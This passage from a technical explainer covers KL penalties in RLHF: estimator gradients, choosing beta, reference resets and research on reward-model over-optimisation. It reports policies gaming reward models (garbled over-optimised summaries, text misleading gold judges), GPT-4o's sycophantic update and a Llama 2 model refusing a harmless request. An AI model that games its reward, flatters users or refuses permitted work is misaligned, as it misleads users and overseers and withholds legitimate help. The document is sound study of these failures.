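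$k_3$ can be much less accurate when the policy is far from its reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, drew 10,000 samples from a narrow bell curve and estimated its divergence from a wide one. The true value was 1.134. Over four runs, $k_1$ gave averages between 1.126 and 1.135, while $k_3$ gave averages between 0.66 and 0.98. The $k_3$ average depends on extremely rare samples with an enormous $\rho$, which 10,000 draws usually miss. The variance of $k_3$ is infinite for these bell curves. It can't be infinite for a language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit, but $k_3$ has the same difficulty when the policy has become far more concentrated than its reference.

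According to the PyTorch documentation for TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library, $k_3$ is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the code passes in. On tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative and looks plausible, but it estimates neither direction of the KL divergence.

### Why a good estimate can have the wrong gradient

Training depends on the penalty's gradient more than its value, and there are two ways to get that gradient. The first is to put the estimate *in the reward*, as in the worked example. The learning algorithm then treats the estimate as a fixed number and multiplies it by $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, the direction that makes the response more likely. The second is to use the estimate *as a loss*, adding $\beta k$ to the training loss and differentiating through the formula. PPO typically puts $k_1$ in the reward, and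 GRPO uses $k_3$ as a loss.

The product rule gives the gradient that a correct penalty should have:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\ln\rho\;\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big]$$

The second sum is zero because probabilities always add up to one. The remaining term is the log-ratio times $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, which is what $k_1$ in the reward produces.

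Differentiating a sampled KL estimate as a loss omits part of the KL's gradient. When the policy changes, both the log-ratio of each response and the probability of drawing that response change, but a loss computed on responses already drawn captures only the change in the log-ratio. For $k_1$, the derivative is $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, which averages to zero and doesn't depend on the reference policy. Using $k_1$ as a loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, even though its value is an unbiased estimate of the KL.

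When $k_2$ is used as a loss, its gradient, $-\ln\rho\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, is correct, even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. Liu and colleagues prove that using $k_2$ as a loss is equivalent on average to using $k_1$ in the reward, provided the samples are on-policy.

The derivative of $k_3$ is $(1-\rho)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)$. Liu and colleagues describe $1-\rho$ as a first-order approximation to $-\ln\rho$. It is accurate when the two policies nearly agree and poor elsewhere:

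| Policy's probability relative to the reference | Correct coefficient ($k_1$ in reward, $k_2$ as loss) | $k_3$ as loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 2 times higher | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times lower | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| 100 times lower | −4.61 | −99 |

A positive coefficient pushes the response's probability down. With $k_3$ as a loss, the coefficient never exceeds 1, however far the probability has risen above the reference. When the probability has fallen far below the reference, a rare sample can cause a huge update.

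The algebra also identifies which divergence $k_3$ does penalise. Since $\nabla\ln\pi$ averages to zero under the policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(1-\rho)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL, which penalises new responses less than the reverse KL does. In the earlier example of four responses, the reverse KL penalty at $\beta=1$ held the flawed answer D to a probability of 0.158. With a forward KL penalty instead, the best policy is $\pi(y)=\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. D's probability is then 0.815 at the same $\beta$, and reducing it to 0.158 requires a $\beta$ of about 4.6.

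### Samples from an older policy, and rewards on a shifting scale

The proof that $k_2$ is correct as a loss treats a whole response as one action, but training code usually applies the formula token by token. A token-level $k_2$ loss corrects each token for its own log-ratio, but not for leading to later tokens where the policy has drifted further. With $k_1$ in the reward, the learning algorithm can assign those later penalties to the early token.

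Many training runs also make several updates from one batch of responses, so after the first update the responses come from a slightly older policy. An unbiased gradient then needs *importance weights*, which multiply each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. PPO already applies this ratio to everything in the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that implementations with a separate KL loss usually omit the ratio from that loss, and they propose adding the weights and PPO's clipping to it.

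GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation among the responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't rescale the separate KL loss. Dividing by a standard deviation of $s$ has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. A prompt whose responses all score nearly the same therefore gets almost no effective penalty, and training magnifies the tiny differences between their scores. Liu and colleagues give an example in which rewards of 0.99999 and 1.00001 become −0.87 and +0.87, and they suggest setting a minimum for the standard deviation.

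### What happened when the estimators competed

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems. They drew eight responses per problem, kept the training on-policy and set $\beta$ to 0.5 for every penalty. The figures are average scores on mathematics benchmarks and on general reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general | 7B, maths | 7B, general |
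|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL penalty | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| $k_1$ as loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| $k_2$ as loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| $k_3$ as loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

The run with $k_1$ as a loss behaved almost exactly like the run without a penalty, as expected from the algebra. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it drifted further from the reference late in training. $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference than $k_3$ did and gave steadier rewards.

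Neither working penalty produced a better model, however. Both removed around half the gain in mathematics and most of the gain in general reasoning. The experiment confirms which formulas restrain the policy, and how strongly, at the same coefficient. It doesn't show which is best after tuning, because $\beta = 0.5$ is a strong penalty and the team did not tune $\beta$ separately for each formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) observes that nobody had systematically studied the many ways of putting these estimators into the objective, although several open-source libraries had already adopted them.

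### Choosing β

With the estimator settled, developers still have to choose $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they fixed a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ to reach it:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=(1+0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}},\qquad e=\frac{d}{d^*}-1\ \text{ clipped to between } -0.2 \text{ and } 0.2$$

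Here $d$ is the current divergence, $d^*$ is the target and $e$ is the error. If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 8.8, the error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 12 nats the raw error is 0.5, which the clip cuts to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. This is the most $\beta$ can change in one update, and at that rate it takes about 35 updates to double. The style experiments ran for nearly 2,000 updates, so the controller had time to adjust $\beta$ without reacting to every noisy estimate. An adaptive version of PPO from 2017 changed its coefficient more abruptly, by doubling or halving it.

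A KL target has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the rewards. But it only controls how far the policy moves, and doesn't ensure that moving that far is beneficial. If the target is 8 nats, the controller will relax the penalty to reach it even if the true reward peaked at 3 nats.

According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed $\beta$, and many recipes for training reasoning use no penalty at all. The training library TRL has removed its adaptive controller. Developers still watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

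### Resetting the reference

Another option is to keep $\beta$ fixed and replace the reference with a copy of the current policy every few hundred steps. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, and the penalty then grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference. *ProRL*, a 2025 recipe for long training runs on reasoning tasks, introduced these resets because the KL term had come to outweigh the reward.

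In theory, resets simply weaken the anchor. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $i$ rounds is

$$\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. This is the policy that a single round would reach with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. In the four-response example, starting with a cautious $\beta$ of 4, four rounds give the flawed answer D a probability of 0.158, and eight rounds give it 0.952.

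Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets can do better in practice than this suggests. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large reward model as the source of true preferences, both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. For the general instructions in AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano filled both roles. The table gives the share of comparisons with reference responses that each policy won, after the team had tuned $\beta$ for each method:

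| Task and model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets improved results on summaries by 8 to 16 points in three of the four cases. For Pythia 1B, lowering a fixed $\beta$ did not work as well as resets. The team also tried a decaying penalty, which kept the original reference and used $\beta/i$ in round $i$, so that it had the same theoretical optimum as resets in every round. It clearly beat a fixed penalty but did not do as well as resets.

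Since the optimum was the same, the advantage must come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues observed that after each reset the gradient first grew and the reward rose quickly. Later in the round the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. They argue that a reset at that point keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate, whereas a decaying penalty keeps pulling it towards the original model. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they show only that these quantities changed together during training.

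The results on instructions are a reason for caution about resets, which gained at most half a point and lost 3.6 points with the largest model. Those runs may have been too short, at only 500 or 1,000 steps. On summaries, the team found that longer rounds worked better, but usually reset every 200 steps because rounds of 400 required too much computation.

### Limits on each update

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually have another restraint that is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. A *trust region* limits how far one round of updates can move the policy from $\pi_t$, the latest version, which generated the current batch. PPO approximates one by clipping. For each token it computes $u=\pi/\pi_t$, the token's new probability divided by its probability when sampled, and maximises

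$$\min\big(u\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. If a token has a positive advantage and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the incentive to raise its probability disappears once it is 20% above its value at sampling.

The next batch starts from the new policy, so these limits compound. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of 100 batches ends up about 80 million times as likely as it was. Clipping alone therefore doesn't bound the total drift. A KL penalty, in turn, doesn't prevent a single large update, because it only takes effect after the policy has moved.

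PPO training on human feedback has traditionally used both. He and colleagues argue that the two restraints increasingly conflict, because the policy has to stay near both its starting point $\pi_0$ and the latest version $\pi_t$, and the overlap shrinks as these move apart. They replace the pair with one weighted penalty:

$$\beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

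This is provably equivalent to a penalty measured from a single reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after training $\pi_t$ gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With $\alpha=0.1$, the combined reference gives them 0.15 and 0.85, which is much closer to $\pi_t$ than to $\pi_0$.

Unlike resets, this moving reference does not let go of the starting point. Each round's best policy is proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A/\beta}$. Training settles when a round no longer changes the policy, and setting $\pi=\pi_t$ gives

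$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{A(y)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

This is the solution for an ordinary KL penalty with strength $\alpha\beta$. The $\pi_t$ term slows convergence without changing the final policy, whose possible distance from $\pi_0$ is determined by the $\pi_0$ term.

He and colleagues tested the idea by adding both penalties to PPO and training on conversations about helpfulness. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, standard PPO beat the starting model in 80.9% of 1,000 test cases. The version with both penalties and no clipping won 88.4%, and keeping the clipping raised that to 90.4%. Both versions also earned more reward than standard PPO at the same divergence from the starting model, so the improvement did not come only from moving further away from it.

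## Over-optimisation when the anchor is weak

Over-optimisation occurs when further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. In the earlier four-response example, lowering $\beta$ too far caused this because the reward model overrated one bad answer. Developers don't know a real reward model's flaws in advance, so researchers have measured how far a policy can move from the base policy before its answers get worse, and whether a KL penalty changes that.

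### How over-optimisation differs from overfitting

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. Lambert's *Over Optimization* contrasts this with over-optimisation, where the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is not quite the right measure.

Testing on new prompts can therefore reveal overfitting but miss over-optimisation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small language models that scored answers from 0 to 9. On held-out prompts, most policies eventually earned the top score from the judge used in training. A larger judge, which had supplied the small judges' training labels, gave the same policies lower and lower scores.

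An overfitted reward model can still cause the policy to over-optimise. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split a set of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This test detects flaws specific to one half of the data. It would miss a flaw shared by both halves, such as labellers favouring confident answers over correct ones, because both scores would keep rising.

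### What over-optimised text looks like

Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies with different KL coefficients against an early version of their reward model, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the labellers liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

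The team published eight summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model. Summaries could be up to 48 tokens long, so the divergence averaged at least about 5.2 nats per token. At 5.2 nats, a typical token is about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model.

For a Reddit post about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge, the policy wrote a summary that began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer" and ended with a misspelt plea for help. All eight summaries contain "despite", "negatively effecting", "pls" and a run of three question marks, whether the post is about gymnastics, old scars or debt. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The policy had kept some of what made a summary good and added phrases that raised its score.

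The pleas for help resemble a weakness the team found in a later reward model. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary above the original about two-thirds of the time, while a 6.7-billion-parameter version did so about a quarter of the time. The over-optimised policy had trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter model, so a similar flaw may explain the pleas.

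Hand-designed metrics fail in the same way. When the team selected summaries by their ROUGE overlap with human-written ones, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a learned reward model.

Lambert's examples from chat models include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that models repeat because they happen to raise the score. People have also complained of "too much RLHF" when models refuse harmless requests. In 2023, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to kill a Linux process on the grounds that it should not harm living beings. Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for such refusals, because the developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and helpfulness, and system prompts also affected the answers.

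A related failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier announcement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

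Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

This is a clear case of a proxy diverging from what it was meant to measure, but it is weak evidence about KL penalties because OpenAI changed the reward itself. OpenAI also does not mention a penalty in its account, and it did not publish measurements showing that quality rose and then fell as training continued.

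### How far best-of-n moves a policy

Stiennon and colleagues also optimised their reward models by *best-of-n sampling*, which is the selection step of best-of-n fine-tuning without the training. Keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ responses from the SFT model defines a new policy, and we can calculate its KL divergence from the reference instead of measuring it.

Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference's responses that score lower. If ties never occur, a single response from the reference has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of $n$ has rank $u$ when one of the $n$ responses has that rank and the other $n-1$ fall below it, which has density $n\,u^{n-1}$. Selection therefore makes a response of rank $u$ about $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

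$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ when $u$ is the best of $n$ uniform ranks. The divergence is $2.77-0.94=1.84$ nats for $n=16$, 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$, and 10.0 nats for $n=60{,}000$.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives this formula as an upper bound. It can be too high when there are few possible responses. If the reference gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, and the divergence is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula is close to exact when each response is rare and few have the same score, as with long texts.

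Best-of-n cannot move a policy very far because the divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. Reaching 250 nats would take about $10^{109}$ samples per prompt, while PPO reached that distance in an ordinary training run.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation precisely requires far more judgements than researchers can practically collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled about 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team held back 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

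They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its SFT starting point. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment described below. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled them to have a variance of one.

Scores averaged over many prompts form smooth curves, but scores on individual prompts do not. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best out of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best out of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

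The gold model thus scored the pothole above the sponge. It stands in for people and makes errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture the gap between its labels and what people want. Policies can also exploit a gold model that they never trained against. Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as their gold judge. When the small judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, policies trained against them eventually earned high gold scores by producing text that misled both. A high gold score therefore does not guarantee a good answer, although a low one is a strong sign of failure.

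### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score, written in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. Each $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is a constant fitted to the results. The $\alpha$ terms describe the initial gain, and the $\beta$ terms describe how quickly it erodes. These values of $\beta$ are unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

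To find the best-of-n peak, set the derivative $\alpha_{\text{bon}}-2\beta_{\text{bon}}d$ to zero:

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

The gold score peaks at a distance of $\alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$, which a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score itself. At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole gain has disappeared.

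For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d-\beta_{\text{RL}}$, and setting it to zero gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1},\qquad R^*=\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*$$

Here the gain falls to zero at $e$ times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. It declines more slowly than for best-of-n.

The table uses invented constants to show the two shapes, with $\alpha_{\text{bon}}=1$, $\beta_{\text{bon}}=0.25$, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=0.6$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.24$:

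| KL (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | about 150 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.87 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |
| 20 | about 1.4 billion | −0.54 | 1.08 (peak) |
| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.47 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n=1{,}000$, or 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Their reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong for very small $d$, because its slope is infinite at $d=0$, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

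As the table shows, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Some of the change in a policy may be unrelated to reward but still add to the divergence. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted gold scores against proxy scores, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that, at the same average reward, PPO and best-of-n summaries were about equally good, but the PPO policy was further from the SFT model. So a KL divergence that is safe for one method is not necessarily safe for another.

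### Why scores fall instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues describe over-optimisation as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They also treat overfitting as a special case of the law, where the measure is the score on a finite sample.

Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain the falling scores. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among responses whose proxy score is $s$ points above average, the gold score is above average by

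$$s\times\frac{\text{variance of the gold score}}{\text{variance of the gold score}+\text{variance of the noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score. The proxy score overstates the real improvement, but the gold score never falls.

A decline requires a different kind of error, which Gao and colleagues think comes mostly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation will then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps. On this interpretation, noise lowers $\alpha$, while failures on unfamiliar responses determine $\beta$. The argument about noise assumes that the errors are not heavy-tailed, an assumption the next section examines.

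### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the policy size and the amount of data held fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell as the proxy grew.

Because $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is in an exponent, a small decrease in it can move the peak far. In the invented example, reducing it from 0.24 to 0.20 raises the peak gold score from 1.08 to 1.48 and moves the peak from 20 nats to 55. A KL limit tuned for one reward model may therefore be much too tight for a better one or much too loose for a worse one.

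More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's labels little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as those four passes, brought it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the constants change with the amount of data.

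Policy size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that larger policies are no better at exploiting a reward model.

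Liu, Yu and colleagues found a similar benefit from larger judges. They fine-tuned judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give a score without reasoning first. The larger judges generally delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but every policy had over-optimised by the end of training.

Gao and colleagues also use their formula to estimate the benefit of refitting the reward model to new comparisons during training. Suppose that training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and that the constants stay the same. The total gain is then

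$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)+\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\ln k$$

In the invented example, four rounds raise the gold score at 20 nats from 1.08 to 2.57. This prediction assumes that distances in $d$ add up across rounds, and it must fail for large $k$ because it implies that the gain grows without limit.

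### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested a KL penalty with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that penalised policies had no measurably higher gold score than unpenalised ones at the same KL divergence. Stronger penalties made the policy stop moving sooner, at a point that an unpenalised run also passed through on the curve of gold score against KL divergence. They compare this to early stopping, which means ending a training run before the results get worse.

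The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. This is expected in theory, because the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at the same KL distance from the reference. In this experiment the extra proxy reward came with no increase in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Lambert's chapter states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, but Gao and colleagues' measurements do not support this.

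A KL penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a developer had to stop the run at the right moment. With a strong enough penalty, the divergence levelled off, and training could continue without moving the policy much further from the base. In both cases, the developer still needs to know roughly where the gold score peaks.

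Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's limit on each update still applied in their unpenalised runs and made divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly. They say they do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

Later experiments with different models mostly agree. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO against a 14-billion-parameter judge, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies over-optimised similarly at every weight. A stronger penalty would presumably have held the policy closer to the reference, as in the earlier mathematics experiment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar sweep with Pythia 1B, in which larger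 coefficients kept the policy at low divergences but limited its exploration. The paper's own method suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, and reached a higher peak gold score, at a moderate divergence, than any of the penalties. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty controlling how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets, and their results qualify this finding. Longer rounds between resets gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and gold reward, so the gold score did not depend on KL divergence alone. Gao and colleagues tested only penalties measured from the original policy.

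*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing it. That description fits a fixed penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model or more comparisons helped more than the penalty did, and both raised the peak.

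### The most that a KL budget can buy

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how far a policy should move given the amount of data used to train its reward model. It begins with a limit that applies even to a perfect reward model.

The limit follows from the earlier derivation, which showed that the KL-penalised objective cannot exceed $\beta\ln Z$ for any reward. Here $\beta$ is again the strength of a KL penalty. Let $r$ be the true reward, and let $K$ be the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Then

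$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta K\;\le\;\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

Now suppose that the true rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a normal distribution, the logarithm on the right equals $\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Substituting this and subtracting $\mu$ gives a limit on the gain over the reference:

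$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\;\le\;\beta K+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This holds for every positive $\beta$, so we can choose the value that gives the tightest limit. That value is $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, which makes the two terms equal, and their sum is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

A KL budget of 1 nat can raise the true reward by at most 1.41 standard deviations, and a budget of 4 nats by at most 2.83, so quadrupling the budget only doubles the limit. Best-of-$n$ comes close to this limit when the judge is perfect. At $n=16$, the budget is 1.84 nats and the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, while the best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The limit grows with the square root of the budget, which explains why Gao and colleagues' formulas use the square root of the KL divergence.

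### Why more data allows only a slightly larger budget

A second limit arises because a real reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons, $M$. Aouad and colleagues assume that each response has an independent reward, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, they give no information about the rest, whose expected reward is the average $\mu$.

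Only some of the compared responses are suitable answers to a new prompt. If that share is $p$, there are about $2pM$ useful candidates, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of them. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows only with the square root of $\ln N$, because high values become rare so quickly. A calculation like the one above gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. Combining the two limits gives

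$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$, a larger budget no longer raises the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1%, the useful budget would be $\ln 6{,}001$, or 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 11.0 nats, and the largest possible gain would rise by about 12%, from 4.17 to 4.69 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this limit. Their method compares every pair in a fixed set of responses. A set of $m$ responses contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so $M$ comparisons are enough to rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, or 775 when $M$ is 300,000. For very large $M$, the logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is about half the logarithm of $M$, so the achievable gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the limit.

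They conclude that the KL budget should grow with $\ln(pM)$, because a larger budget risks over-optimisation. The proof shows only that the gain must level off. Their proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy reward always equals its average true reward, and raising one cannot lower the other. True reward falls when a trained reward model overrates some responses, and the proof does not cover that case.

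### Testing the limit with a larger gold model

Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth experimentally. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which the team split into 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in total. Smaller datasets used fewer prompts, down to two, which gave 600 comparisons.

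They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each dataset size they tried best-of-n with values of $n$ up to 8,192, or 8.0 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score. They then checked which function of $M$ best fitted these peaks. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each function explains:

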